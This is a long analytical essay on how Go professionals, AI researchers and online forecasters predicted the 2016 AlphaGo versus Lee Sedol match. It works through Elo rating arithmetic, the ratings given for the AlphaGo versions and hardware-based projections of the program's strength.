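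Analysts looked for the losing move. According to Uberdude, An placed it late in the game. Uberdude himself blamed careless timing and an odd seventh move, which Lee seemed to have chosen to take AlphaGo away from its training. In *The Game That Changed the World*, wineandgolover posted a translation of an article on the game by Li Zhe, a Chinese 6 dan. According to its title, the article explained Lee's strategy and "AlphaGo's weakness". Reviewers had used the same method on the October games, and in any lost game they can find a move by the loser to blame.

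Ke Jie had revised his opinion further. By 10 March he put his own chance of beating AlphaGo at 60 to 70%, according to a report on the Chinese site Sina cited by Hyung-Gu Lynn, a specialist on Korea at the University of British Columbia. Those are much lower odds than someone who expected Lee to win 5–0 would have given himself. One amateur, the forum member pookpooi, became slightly less confident in AlphaGo. He had voted for it to win 5–0 because he thought Lee would keep underestimating it, but after the first game he expected it to win only three or more games, since Lee now knew better.

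A few players began to doubt how they judged moves. Simba, a strong amateur, asked about a corner move in the first game that was bad according to theory, and wondered whether the professionals had missed something. On 11 March, after the second game against Lee Sedol, *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* (2016) asked who, apart from AlphaGo, could now check human commentators' opinions. The commentators had judged one phase of play differently from AlphaGo, which reportedly rated itself steadily ahead. The post also noted that chess programs had found many errors in classic commentaries. If AlphaGo was the better judge, some moves that reviewers had marked as mistakes in the October games may have been good.

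Most of the argument about AlphaGo's strength ended after the third game. Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* quotes analysts who wrote that AlphaGo had won so convincingly that experienced players no longer doubted its strength. Uberdude, looking back after the fifth game, wrote that he had expected Lee to win 5–0 or 4–1, "but with a big uncertainty", because he did not know how much AlphaGo had improved since October, which turned out to be a lot.

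## Go programmers and AI researchers who picked a winner

Go professionals could judge AlphaGo's moves, but few knew how such programs improve. Programmers and AI researchers knew this, and some had spent decades building game-playing programs, but most of those who named a winner still chose Lee. The clearest prediction of an AlphaGo win comes from a computer scientist who described it only after the first game.

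| Forecaster | Forecast | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Jonathan Schaeffer | Lee wins | 27 January |
| Anders Kierulf | Lee wins, but loses one or two games | Before the match |
| Marie-Liesse Cauwet and Olivier Teytaud | DeepMind's optimism might prove reliable | Just before the match |
| Zhou Zhihua | Lee wins 5–0 or 4–1 | 9 March, after the first game |
| William Wang | Lee wins, most likely 4–1 | 9 March, after the first game |
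| Cheng Jingde | Lee will probably lose | After the first game |
| Ken Regan | Go holds out until at least 2030 | 11 March, after the second game |

### Schaeffer's child prodigy

Schaeffer, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, designed the draughts (checkers) program Chinook. In 2007 it solved the game, meaning it worked out the result of perfect play from the starting position. He told *Nature* in January, in the interviews that Scientific American reprinted, that he would put his money on the human. He thought of AlphaGo as a "child prodigy" that had quickly learned to play really good Go but didn't have much experience. In chess and draughts, he said, experience had mattered a lot.

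He also compared AlphaGo with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov. He said it began beating grandmasters regularly in 1989 and took another eight years to beat Kasparov. Schaeffer did not expect Go to take as long. He thought the gap between AlphaGo and the best players had shrunk enormously, and that with more work and computing power the program could close it "within a year or two".

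Schaeffer was wrong about the March match, but his timescale was much better than the decade that many researchers had in mind. His forecast was also less consistent than it seems, because the program he was judging was more than three months old and would have had five months of further work by the time it met Lee. Someone who thinks a program could catch up within a year should give it a fair chance after five months. Schaeffer gave no odds, though, and betting on the human is consistent with any chance of a human win above 50%.

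What he meant by experience is less clear. The Alberta computer scientist Martin Müller, whose group developed the Go program Fuego, compared the two players in a lecture between the fourth and fifth games. In the slides, *Mastering the Game of Go*, Müller (2016) credits Lee with thousands of games against top human players and AlphaGo with many millions against itself. So AlphaGo had played far more games, but almost none against opponents that played differently from it. David Silver, one of its lead developers, told *Nature* that humans have tricks "that we're not able to train against". Lee's win in the fourth game suggests that this was a real weakness, though AlphaGo lost only that game.

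### Why chess took eight years

Müller's lecture also briefly covered the history of matches between people and machines. The chess master David Levy had bet that no program would beat him within ten years. He won easily in 1977 and with more difficulty in 1978 and 1979, but in 1989 he lost 4–0 to Deep Thought, the predecessor of IBM's Deep Blue. Kasparov beat Deep Blue 4–2 in February 1996 and lost the rematch 3.5–2.5 in May 1997.

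Part of the delay came from the way chess programs gain strength. Deep Blue relied on looking many moves ahead, and with efficient pruning, each extra turn multiplied the number of positions to examine by about six. IBM took years to design and make special chips that raised the search speed from under a million positions a second to about 200 million. By this rough estimate, a 200-fold increase in speed lets a program look only about three turns further ahead.

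People also had to write the rules the machine used to judge positions, and they improved these rules with advice from grandmasters. Chinook depended on its programmers in a similar way, and Müller describes it as the work of decades. People add experience to this kind of program by hand. When it loses a game, they find out why and change a rule. This slow work may be what Schaeffer had in mind.

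Neither cause applied to AlphaGo to the same extent. The October version ran on ordinary processors and graphics chips. Google disclosed in May 2016 that the March version had run on its Tensor Processing Units, chips it had designed for neural networks in general, so DeepMind did not have to wait for hardware built for Go. *Part 4* (2016), a blog post written after the match, quotes a tweet in which Hassabis said that DeepMind was using roughly as much computing power as against Fan, because adding machines brought diminishing returns. A much larger search therefore probably didn't close the gap with Lee. AlphaGo also used a value network instead of hand-written rules to evaluate positions. Müller's slides recall that Go researchers had considered position evaluation "hopeless" before AlphaGo. In *The battle between man and machine* (Prieur, 2016), Hassabis says that programmers can write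 down rules for evaluating a chess position, but that in Go "that's impossible". AlphaGo could therefore improve its position evaluation by training, whereas evaluation was the part of a chess program that had taken people the most work to improve.

AlphaGo took dozens of developers and massive amounts of testing, according to Müller, and people still had to decide what to change in the networks and the search. Like IBM, DeepMind had trouble measuring its program, because the only full test against a player like Lee was the match itself.

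The eight years are a doubtful measure even for chess. The IBM team went from a clear loss to Kasparov to a narrow win over him in fifteen months. Anyone who used the analogy therefore had to decide whether the October version of AlphaGo was more like the chess machine of 1989 or that of 1996, and the games against Fan Hui could not show which. Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo who studies chess, wrote in *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* that Kasparov had played about 200 rating points below his usual level against Deep Blue. A player 200 points weaker than an opponent scores about 24%. If Regan is right, Kasparov might have held out for longer at his usual strength.

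Backgammon was arguably a better comparison. TD-Gammon, a program by the IBM researcher Gerald Tesauro, learned by playing against itself and was very close to the top human experts by 1992, according to Müller's timeline. None of the forecasters in the table used this example to argue for AlphaGo. The omission is partly understandable, because the dice in backgammon make it easier to learn from self-play by forcing a program into varied positions, which a Go program has to find itself.

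### Whether self-play would stop working

Zhou Zhihua, a machine-learning researcher at Nanjing University, told Zhu Shiqi of Phoenix that, judging by what DeepMind had published, AlphaGo would lose 5–0 or 4–1. He thought that self-play would stall. Phoenix printed the interview on 9 March, after Lee had lost the first game, but in it Zhou speaks of the match as still to come.

Zhou described self-play as two learning models that supply each other with training examples whose labels may be wrong. According to theory, he said, this works while both models are fairly good and very different from each other. As they improve they become more alike, until neither can learn from the other. How far they get depends on the supply of reliable examples, which here meant games by players of Lee's standard. He compared the models to two children at amateur 1 dan who play only each other. They may reach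 2 dan, but they would not reach 4 or 5 dan even by playing ten million games a day.

Zhou's argument was serious, and it fitted what outsiders knew about the training data, which came mostly from amateur games. But the labels in Go are better than he allowed. The rules determine who has won a finished game, so a network that learns from its own games gets a correct result every time, even though that result doesn't show which moves were responsible. The *Nature* paper reported that the policy network, after training by self-play, won more than 80% of its games against the version that had only imitated people. During self-play, DeepMind picked the network's opponents at random from earlier versions, partly to keep them varied.

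Zhou could have replied that AlphaGo might still have a ceiling below Lee's level, which nobody outside DeepMind could rule out in March 2016. The clearest answer came in 2017, when AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind trained without any human games, beat the March version 100–0.

Zhou also made an argument that favoured AlphaGo. Lee had seen none of the program's recent games, which Zhou compared to walking into an ambush. Years earlier Zhou had played Handtalk, a Go program by Chen Zhixing. It seemed formidable for a game or two, but once he knew its weaknesses he could beat it while giving it a nine-stone handicap. He therefore thought it would be normal for AlphaGo to win one game, perhaps because Lee was nervous. He would accept that it had reached the top only if professionals still thought so after playing it online for some time. By this reasoning, Lee should have done better as the match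 went on. Lee won the fourth game but lost the fifth.

William Wang, an AI researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, gave Phoenix a similar forecast. He thought AlphaGo was unlikely to win even two games unless it had improved dramatically or DeepMind had retuned it on Lee's old games. Wang stressed that people learn from a few examples while a computer needs many. That difference mattered less in Go than in most fields, because DeepMind could produce as many examples as its time and computers allowed.

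### Kierulf's list of improvements

Anders Kierulf, who develops the Go software SmartGo and plays at amateur 3 dan, gave more detail on what could change by March. DeepMind had trained the value network on 30 million positions, and Kierulf pointed out that it could use 100 million. It could also further train the policy that chooses moves in the quick play-outs, use the better play-outs to train the value network, and adjust the weight AlphaGo gave to each. It could add a library of openings so that Lee couldn't exploit the same corner mistake in several games.

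Kierulf expected the March version to be "a different beast", and he noted that Google had chosen both the opponent and the date. He weighed this against the weaknesses that reviewers had found in the October games and the kinds of position that had rarely come up in them. AlphaGo had fought only one ko, and nobody knew how it would handle a long one or several unsettled fights at once. Kierulf couldn't say how much five months of work would improve AlphaGo, but he bet that Lee would win the match and lose a game or two.

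Kierulf stated no figure, but if he thought one loss and two losses equally likely, he was giving AlphaGo about a one-in-five chance of winning the match. He had good reasons to expect a much stronger program but no way to quantify them, whereas AlphaGo's weaknesses were visible in the game records.

Rémi Coulom, the author of the Go program Crazy Stone, had earlier predicted that a computer would beat the best players in about ten years. He thought AlphaGo had a weakness that more training would not remove. The blog post *Part 4* reports his argument that the network could not pass information further than 13 points across the board. The network's first layer covers 5 by 5 points, which reaches two points in each direction, and each of eleven later layers covers 3 by 3 points and adds one more. Opposite edges are 18 points apart, so the network could choose a move near one edge without any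 information about a fight at the other.

The same post quotes Myungwan Kim's complaint that AlphaGo made "5-dan mistakes" because it struggled with the whole board. Coulom's point offered a plausible cause, but the limit applied to the policy network, which only proposes moves. The value network's final layers combined information from every point, and each play-out ran to the end of the game, when the program counted the whole board. Lee's one win doesn't support Coulom's explanation either. Müller thought AlphaGo had probably got lost among many interlocking threats in a single complicated fight, where the threats worked only when all of them were combined.

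### Leaving the question to DeepMind

Cauwet and Teytaud discussed the match in *Human vs Machine*, published by CNRS News that week. Teytaud had worked on the Go program MoGo. The two researchers accepted the low opinion of the October version, writing that Fan was far from world class, that experts said he had been ahead for much of his match, and that a player like Lee would have beaten the same program comfortably. They wrote that DeepMind's engineers agreed but claimed the new version was much more powerful.

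Only DeepMind could test this claim, so Cauwet and Teytaud concluded that its optimistic forecast "could thus prove reliable". They didn't name a winner, but theirs was one of the better treatments of the question because they distinguished between what anyone could learn from the Fan games and what only the developers could know. They didn't discuss how much to discount DeepMind's statements given that it was promoting the match.

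The South Korean analysts Kim Seok-won, Ahn Seong-won and Chu Hyeong-seok (2016) raised the same possibility from public evidence in a February report for their country's Software Policy and Research Institute. They noted that Fan had grown up and learned Go in China, and argued that AlphaGo had in effect beaten a Chinese 2 dan and that humans might lose their superiority in Go sooner than people had thought.

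### Forecasts that surfaced after the first game

Cheng Jingde, a computer scientist at Saitama University in Japan, is the only researcher in the table who says he expected Lee to lose. He made the claim in an article written after the first game for the Chinese journal *Science and Technology Review*, under a title that calls AlphaGo's victory inevitable (Cheng 2016). He says he made his prediction after the January announcement and thought Lee would find it hard to win and easy to lose.

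The earlier forecast that Cheng quotes is more cautious than the title. He wrote that the match would look bad for Lee if AlphaGo had a general ability to learn, evaluate itself and improve, and if Lee differed from Fan only in experience, not fundamentally. Cheng then takes the result of the first game as evidence that AlphaGo had this ability and could close the gap quickly. If Lee had won, Cheng could just as easily have said that one of the conditions had failed. His reasoning was better than most, since he asked how fast a program improves once it can judge its own results. But he doesn't say where he published the forecast, so readers can't check from the article when he made it or whether he left anything out.

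Zhou's and Wang's forecasts also appeared after the first game, but they are less suspect because people seldom invent a prediction that is already going wrong. Regan's is credible for the same reason. He had once extrapolated a trend in how well computers play different games, and after AlphaGo's second win he admitted that he had expected humans to stay ahead of computers at Go until at least 2030.

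Recollections gathered after a match make forecasters as a group look more accurate than they were, even if everyone is honest, because people who were right are more likely to mention it. Suppose that 20 of 100 researchers expected AlphaGo to win, that half of these say so afterwards, and that only a tenth of the other 80 mention their mistake. A reader would find ten correct forecasts and eight wrong ones, and might conclude that most researchers had expected AlphaGo to win.

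Wang had expected Lee to win, but he does not mention this in Wang (2016), an article in *Machine Learning* written after the match. He credits AlphaGo's success to a well-chosen problem, the combination of deep networks with tree search, and careful engineering. DeepMind had described all of these in January, but they had not persuaded him that AlphaGo would win.

### Russell, Selman and Rossi after game one

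Journalists also spoke to researchers who avoided picking a winner. The day before the match, the French AI researcher Jean-Gabriel Ganascia said only that a win for the machine would be an important symbolic moment (Le Roux and Mollard, 2016, *Game over?*). Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, found AlphaGo more interesting than Deep Blue because its algorithms might have more general uses.

After the first game, Ariel Conn of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with risks from technology, asked three prominent AI researchers for comments. Conn (2016), in *The Human Dethroning Continues*, quotes Bart Selman as saying that the win suggested progress in AI was "clearly accelerating". Progress was faster than most people had forecast, but they may have underestimated its pace from the start, and one game was not enough to show whether it had accelerated.

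Stuart Russell took the win as further evidence that the core techniques of deep learning were surprisingly powerful. He was perhaps even more impressed that AlphaGo, with its search turned off, was better than all previous programs. According to the *Nature* paper, the networks without search played only at about the level of the best earlier programs. Russell also expected much greater improvements in how AlphaGo directed its search.

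Francesca Rossi declined to treat the match as decided. She said it was an occasion for useful discussion "no matter who will win", and hoped the techniques would help with problems outside games, where people and machines would need to cooperate. Joelle Pineau of McGill University in Canada was equally careful about the remaining games. In *Experts*, a set of comments McGill issued the same day, she recalled that many people had expected human-level play to take another decade. Her colleague Gregory Dudek said it had been "only a matter of time" before a computer mastered Go. Zhou, who had predicted that AlphaGo would lose, had said much the same to Phoenix.

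## The rating calculation that gave AlphaGo one chance in ten

Hardly any of the programmers and researchers who predicted a winner gave a probability. Some outside forecasters calculated one from published ratings, using the *Nature* paper's rating for the October version of AlphaGo and the Go Ratings website's rating for Lee Sedol. A standard formula for converting two ratings into a chance of winning gave AlphaGo about a 10% chance in each game.

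### How the formula works

An Elo rating has no meaning by itself, since only the gap between two players' ratings matters. If the opponent leads by D points, a player's expected score is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)).

Since komi rules out draws in Go, the expected score is the chance of winning. Equally rated players have an even chance. A player who is 400 points behind wins about 9% of games, because each 400-point lead multiplies the odds of winning by ten. Conversely, winning a share *p* of games corresponds to a lead of 400 × log₁₀(*p*/(1 − *p*)) points.

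The formula assumes that strength is a single quantity, so odds multiply along a chain of players. If A is a 2-to-1 favourite against B, and B is a 3-to-1 favourite against C, then A should be a 6-to-1 favourite against C, even if they have never played each other. Using ratings to compare AlphaGo with Lee before the match required this assumption.

### The estimate on Good Judgment Open

A commenter on the technology forum Hacker News had collected the players' ratings. AlphaGo had 3140, which would have placed it about 279th in the world on the Go Ratings list, while Fan Hui had 2916 and Lee had 3515. A user of Good Judgment Open put the ratings of AlphaGo and Lee into an online calculator. Lee led by 375 points, and 10^(375/400) is about 8.7, so AlphaGo's expected score was 1/9.7, or 10%. The user worried about having entered the wrong weighting factor, but that factor only controls how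 far ratings move after a game and doesn't affect the expected score.

The 10% was AlphaGo's chance of winning a single game, but the user treated it as the chance of winning the match. A weaker player is much less likely to win three games out of five than to win a single game. The match arithmetic used earlier for Lee's forecast gives AlphaGo a 0.9% chance of winning the match and about a 1 in 1,900 chance of winning it 4–1.

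The user then raised the estimate twice, first by 5 percentage points because AlphaGo was more likely than Lee to improve before March, and then to 25% out of respect for the site's crowd forecast of 55%. This was a much better forecast than the formula's 0.9%, but the improvement came from the two adjustments and from mistaking the chance of winning one game for the chance of winning the match.

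### Where the 3140 came from

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., *Nature*, 2016) describes a tournament between several versions of AlphaGo and five other Go programs, with about five seconds of thinking time per move. A program called BayesElo estimated the ratings that best fitted the results. A tournament like this can only measure the gaps between programs' ratings, because the formula would predict the same results if every rating were 1,000 points higher.

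The researchers put the programs on a human scale by fixing Fan Hui's rating at 2908, his Go Ratings figure when they submitted the paper, and adding his ten games against AlphaGo to the tournament results. They counted all ten games, although they had agreed with Fan that only the five formal ones would decide the match, and ignored the difference in time limits.

Fan had played only one of the programs, the version of AlphaGo that ran on many machines, so his ten games were the only link between the programs' ratings and those of human players. AlphaGo won 80% of them, which the formula converts to a lead of 241 points. The published lead was 232, and the small difference presumably comes from the statistical assumptions in BayesElo. The rating chart drew on thousands of games, as Silver and Hassabis mentioned when they reproduced it in Google's announcement, but nearly all were between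 programs and had almost no effect on the gap between AlphaGo and Fan.

The one-in-ten estimate therefore takes very little data to calculate. Lee was about 600 points ahead of Fan on the human rating list, which made him roughly a 33-to-1 favourite over Fan. AlphaGo had won four games against Fan for every one it lost. Dividing 33 by 4 makes Lee about an 8-to-1 favourite over AlphaGo.

Readers who took the formula from the paper could also get the wrong result, because it was printed with the natural exponential function instead of powers of ten. The printed version gives AlphaGo a 28% chance in each game against Lee. The paper's own example, in which a gap of 230 points gives the higher-rated player a 79% chance of winning, works only with powers of ten.

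In the paper's conclusion, Silver and colleagues wrote that AlphaGo played "at the level of the strongest human players". A rating of 3140 doesn't support this, since it implies that more than 270 people were stronger.

### What a clean sweep can show

The 5–0 result in the formal games sets a lower limit on AlphaGo's strength but no upper limit, because the stronger AlphaGo was, the more likely it was to win every game. By the usual statistical convention, which rejects a hypothesis if it makes the result less than 5% likely, the sweep rules out only win probabilities below about 55% a game. A 55% probability corresponds to a lead of 34 points over Fan, or a rating of about 2942. If AlphaGo had been exactly as strong as Lee, it would have swept Fan 86% of the time. At a rating of 3140, it would have done so only 31% of the time.

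Longer sweeps have the same limitation. AlphaGo Master, a later version, won 60 online games in a row against top professionals in January 2017. By the same test, the streak shows only that it was at least about 500 points stronger than its opponents.

The finite rating of 3140 therefore depends on Fan's two wins in the informal games. With those included, AlphaGo's score is 8–2. The 95% confidence interval for its chance of beating Fan is then 44% to 97%, which corresponds to a rating between about 2870 and 3540. Lee's rating of 3515 is just inside that range. The chart in the *Nature* paper showed confidence intervals, but 3140 circulated on forums without one.

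A simple calculation shows how much those two games matter. Suppose a forecaster before October considered every possible chance of AlphaGo beating Fan in a game equally likely, then weighted each one by how well it explained the result. AlphaGo's chance of winning the match against Lee comes out at about 20% using only the five formal games, and about 3% using all ten. The starting assumption is generous to AlphaGo, since few people in 2015 thought a program as strong as Lee was as plausible as one slightly better than Fan. But the gap between 20% and 3% comes entirely from the informal games, which were much faster than the match in Seoul would be.

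Fan's rating was doubtful too. If he was 100 points stronger than the list showed, AlphaGo's estimated rating would also rise by 100 points, and its chance of beating Lee would be 17% in each game.

### Treating an uncertain rating as known

The calculation on Good Judgment Open used AlphaGo's October rating as though it were current, but even a perfect measurement of the October version would have been out of date by March. *Whole-History Ratings*, a paper by Rémi Coulom that DeepMind's researchers cite for their rating method, treats a player's rating as a function of time. The table shows how the result changes if AlphaGo had gained points after October.

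| AlphaGo's gain since October | Rating | Chance of winning a game against Lee | Chance of winning the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3140 | 10% | 0.9% |
| 100 points | 3240 | 17% | 4% |
| 200 points | 3340 | 27% | 12% |
| 300 points | 3440 | 39% | 31% |
| 400 points | 3540 | 54% | 57% |

The first 100 points of improvement quadruple AlphaGo's chance of winning the match. So the forecast depended mainly on how likely AlphaGo was to gain 300 or 400 points in five months, and the two ratings gave no information about that.

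Applying the formula to a middling rating, such as 3340, does not properly account for doubt about AlphaGo's strength, because it treats that doubt as luck. Luck varies from game to game and tends to even out, but if AlphaGo was stronger than expected, it was stronger in all five games, so their results are correlated.

If a forecaster thinks AlphaGo is equally likely to be 375 points weaker or 375 points stronger than Lee, each game considered by itself is an even contest. The same is true between two players known to be equal, but the likely match scores are very different in the two cases.

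| Score | Players known to be equal | AlphaGo 375 points weaker or stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Lee wins 5–0 | 3% | 29% |
| Lee wins 4–1 | 16% | 17% |
| Lee wins 3–2 | 31% | 4% |
| AlphaGo wins 3–2 | 31% | 4% |
| AlphaGo wins 4–1 | 16% | 17% |
| AlphaGo wins 5–0 | 3% | 29% |

In the second case the match ends 5–0 one way or the other more than half the time. Not knowing which side is stronger is therefore a poor reason to expect a close match, though it may tempt people to predict 3–2. In the Life in 19x19 poll, 21 of the 113 votes went to one of the two 3–2 scores. The forum member CutFirstThinkLater understood this without doing the calculation and expected a lopsided score either way.

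The correlation also raises an underdog's chance of winning the match. Suppose the forecaster puts the probability of the stronger of the two cases for AlphaGo at only one in four. AlphaGo's chance of winning the match is then about 25%, nearly all of it from the case in which it is stronger. If the forecaster instead averages the two cases into a 30% chance per game and treats the games as independent, AlphaGo's chance of winning the match is only 17%.

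The 3% figure for all ten games shows that uncertainty about the October rating was not enough to make AlphaGo a serious contender. To consider it one, a forecaster needed a reason to think the program might have improved a lot. But anyone who gave a large improvement even one chance in ten should have put AlphaGo's chance of winning the match near 10%, roughly ten times what the formula gave.

### The rating of the March version

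Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues published ratings for both versions in October 2017 in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the paper on AlphaGo Zero. They rated the October 2015 version at 3144 and the March 2016 version at 3739. A chart from DeepMind (2017) showed the same increase to a wider audience.

With a rating of 3739 instead of 3140, the calculation gives AlphaGo a lead of 224 points over Lee, a 78% chance of winning each game and a 93% chance of winning the match. The most likely score is 4–1 to AlphaGo, the actual result. This agreement does not by itself show that the formula was sound and only needed an up-to-date rating.

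The check is partly circular, however. In the 2017 paper, Silver and colleagues wrote that they included the Lee match when estimating the ratings because ratings based only on games between versions of AlphaGo were "unrealistically high". Winning four games out of five corresponds to a lead of 241 points, so the match result alone would produce a rating close to the one AlphaGo received, about 224 points above Lee's. That rating is therefore not independent evidence that the formula predicted the result.

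The ratings DeepMind used internally were much higher. *알파고 ELO Rating 이 4500??* (세상의모든계산기, 2016), a post on a South Korean calculator forum, reproduces two accounts of a lecture that David Silver gave at University College London later in March 2016. One puts the March version at about 4500. In the other, a doctoral student who attended recalls a figure above 4000 and says Silver didn't really trust it, because AlphaGo had been playing only versions of itself and might not know about surprising strategies that could beat it. At 4500, AlphaGo would have had a less than 2% chance of losing at least one of five games to Lee, so Lee's win in the fourth game is good evidence that Silver was right to doubt the rating.

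The 4500 reportedly came from games in which the March version gave the October version a four-stone handicap, and stones are hard to convert into points. In the 2016 tournament, starting with four stones raised the ratings of three other programs, Crazy Stone by 597 points, Zen by 525 and Pachi by 458. If the two versions of AlphaGo were about even with four stones, these figures would put the March version between about 3600 and 3740. The *Nature* paper's rough equivalence of 230 points to one amateur dan, which is about one stone, would put it at 4060. Stones are probably worth more between stronger players, who waste less of an early lead, but the same handicap is still compatible with ratings 900 points apart.

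The assumption that strength is a single quantity also did not hold exactly in DeepMind's own tournament. Based on the ratings, the single-machine version of AlphaGo should have won 89% of its games when it gave Crazy Stone four stones, but it won 77%. Against Zen, with the same handicap, it should have won 94% but won 86%. Chance does not easily explain either shortfall. If ratings can be this inaccurate for programs that played each other repeatedly, they are a weaker guide for two players who had never met and whose only common reference point was Fan Hui.

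Different organisations also use different scales. According to 세상의모든계산기, the Korea Baduk Association's formula divides the rating gap by 800, while the usual one divides by 400. Mistakenly applying it to the Go Ratings figures would have given AlphaGo a 25% chance in each game, rather than the 10% that the Good Judgment Open user got from the same two ratings.

Even so, people have taken later ratings at face value. *truth from zero* (2017), a blog post on AlphaGo Zero, compared the program's rating of 5185 with those of the best human players and found a gap of more than 1,500 points. By the formula, the best human would beat it about once in 5,600 games. That estimate relies on a chain of games between programs, linked to human players through the ten games against Fan Hui and the five against Lee Sedol.

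## Projections from hardware and past progress

The rating calculation showed that AlphaGo's chances depended mainly on how much it had improved since October. Forecasters could try to estimate this improvement without seeing any new games, either by extending the trend of past progress in computer Go or by working out how many rating points a program gains from more computing power.

### Dates for a win over the best players

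The older method was to extrapolate from past progress. People had used it, or their own judgement, to predict when a Go program would first beat the best human players.

| Forecaster | Year | Forecast | Implied date | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piet Hut | 1997 | A hundred years, maybe longer | 2097 or later | Judgement |
| Feng-hsiung Hsu | 2007 | Within ten years | 2017 | Growth in computing power |
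| Hiroshi Yamashita | 2011 | Four years | 2015 | Past progress of Go programs |
| Nick Bostrom | 2014 | About a decade | 2024 | A gain of one dan a year |
| Rémi Coulom | 2014 | About ten years | 2024 | Judgement |
| Michael Bowling | 2015 | Five years at most | 2020 or earlier | Judgement |

Hut, an astrophysicist, gave his forecast to the New York Times in the year Deep Blue beat Kasparov. Thompson, Ge and Manso cite it in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) as an example of how hard Go looked then.

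Among the forecasts based on trends, the one by Yamashita, a Japanese Go programmer, came closest. Brundage reports the forecast without the data behind it, but a forecaster in 2011 could have seen the progress of the program Zen. According to *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012), a programmer's blog post, Zen held 1 dan on the KGS server in 2009, 3 dan in 2010 and 4 dan in 2011. A straight line through those ranks reaches about 10 dan in 2015, one rank above the highest that KGS awards.

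Progress then slowed. O Meien, a professional who plays in Japan, wrote in October 2013 that programs had gained almost one handicap stone a year since adopting Monte Carlo methods, but that the gap to the top players had not narrowed in the previous year. He could not say whether programs would ever catch up using the same methods. He suspected that they wasted information by recording only who won each simulated game, and not the margin or the final position. Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014), in *Go-bot, Go*, also described slower progress over the previous few years. They believed programs would "eventually" match the best professionals, but gave no date.

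Bostrom and Coulom made their forecasts during this slowdown. Bostrom wrote in his book *Superintelligence* that programs had been gaining about one dan a year, and that at this rate they might beat the world champion in about a decade. In 2013 programs and a top professional split two games with four handicap stones, which suggests a gap of about four stones. At one stone a year, programs would have closed it by 2017, earlier than Bostrom's estimate. A decade makes sense only if progress slowed to less than half that speed. Coulom based his forecast of ten years, which he gave to *Wired* magazine, on his experience of writing Crazy Stone.

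Brundage thinks Yamashita would have predicted a later date if he had repeated his calculation in 2015. If so, Yamashita's forecast was good partly because he made it before the slowdown, and more data would have made it worse. On the day before the Seoul match, Brundage also called the forecast one year off, so he seems to have already expected AlphaGo to win.

Bowling, whose program had essentially solved a two-player form of poker, gave his five-year limit when Brundage asked him at an AI conference in early 2015. Brundage doesn't record Bowling's reasons, but he uses the answer to question DeepMind's claim that experts had expected the milestone to take another decade. He argues that no one had surveyed the experts properly and that the quotations in circulation were "cherry-picked".

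Hsu's predicted date was off by only a year, but he expected a different method to succeed. He had helped design Deep Blue, and Reliable Plant's *Brute-force analysis needed to master complex game* describes his plan to master Go with the same kind of exhaustive calculation. He expected a special-purpose machine a million times more powerful than Deep Blue within a decade. A Go player has about six times as many moves to choose from as a chess player, so a millionfold gain in speed offsets the extra choices only when looking seven or eight moves ahead. Hsu therefore proposed ways to discard large numbers of moves without examining them. AlphaGo needed far less power than he expected. Thompson and colleagues estimate that it used about 7,500 times as much as Deep Blue, and Silver and colleagues report that against Fan it evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against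 Kasparov.

### Brundage's projection

The British Go Journal reported that processor speeds had kept doubling every two years, but this had done little to strengthen Go programs because the best programs' methods could not use the extra speed. Monte Carlo tree search could use it, and according to the 2012 blog post about Zen, the existing program might become world champion with a few more orders of magnitude of computing time.

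Chess programmers had already planned machines this way. Thompson and colleagues quote the Deep Blue team's rule that each tenfold increase in speed added about 200 rating points, and they estimate 242 points from their own data on chess programs from 1957 to 2019.

In an essay published on 8 March, Brundage projected AlphaGo's strength from its hardware. Silver and colleagues had tested versions of the program on different numbers of processors, allowing two seconds a move. In Brundage's account, ratings rose from about 2200 with 48 CPUs and one GPU to well over 3000 with 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs. He plotted the ratings against the number of GPUs and extended the trend to the equivalent of about five minutes a move, which is 150 times as much computing. The line reached about 3500, close to Lee's 3515, which by the Elo formula would have made the match close to even. The projection did not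 include any improvement to the algorithm.

He assumed constant returns to hardware, so that each doubling of computing power would add as many points near Lee's level as it had at lower levels. He acknowledged that this might be false but argued that "naive models often beat no models".

The assumption behind Brundage's result is weaker than it seems, because it requires only that the gain from each doubling stop falling. AlphaGo gained more than 200 rating points per doubling from one GPU to eight. From eight GPUs to 176, about four and a half doublings, its rating rose from 2890 to 3140, or 56 points per doubling. Going from two seconds to five minutes of thinking time is just over seven doublings, so AlphaGo needed about 50 points from each to get from 3140 to 3500.

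The thinking time is a bigger problem. At five minutes a move, AlphaGo would have used up its two hours after 24 moves, but each side made about 90 moves in the third and fourth games in Seoul. Two hours spread over 90 moves is 80 seconds a move.

The starting point is also wrong, because Silver and colleagues had used the ten games against Fan to place the programs on the human scale, and AlphaGo did not play those games at two seconds a move. It had up to 30 seconds a move in the informal games and spent about 45 minutes on the first formal game. Its rating of 3140 therefore already included the benefit of thinking for much longer than two seconds, and Brundage's line added most of that benefit a second time. The time allowance only doubled between London and Seoul. At 50 points a doubling, AlphaGo would have reached about 3190 and had a 13% chance of winning each game against Lee. Even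 two doublings would have taken it only to 3240, with a 4% chance of winning the match.

Besides the projection, Brundage cited the significant improvements he expected to the algorithm, DeepMind's hiring of Fan to help, and Hassabis's confidence. He wrote that together these considerations gave AlphaGo "a very good chance of beating Lee Sedol". His conclusion was right, and it does not depend on the projection.

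### Whether returns stayed constant

Later evidence partly supports the assumption. Thompson and colleagues found that Go programs gained about 246 points for every tenfold increase in computing power, or 74 for each doubling, which is slightly more than Brundage needed. But the figure comes from comparing different programs, and newer programs tend to have better algorithms as well as more computing power, so some of the gain probably came from the algorithms.

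Hassabis said AlphaGo's computing power was kept roughly the same in Seoul because adding machines brought diminishing returns. This contrasts with the previous finding, but the two are compatible. Processors that search the same tree at once have to avoid repeating one another's work, which gets harder as their number grows. A program that thinks for longer on the same machines doesn't have this problem, so the gains from extra time may diminish more slowly.

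The rating points from the hardware test may also be inflated, because the test consisted of games between versions of AlphaGo, and DeepMind later found that such games give unrealistically high ratings.

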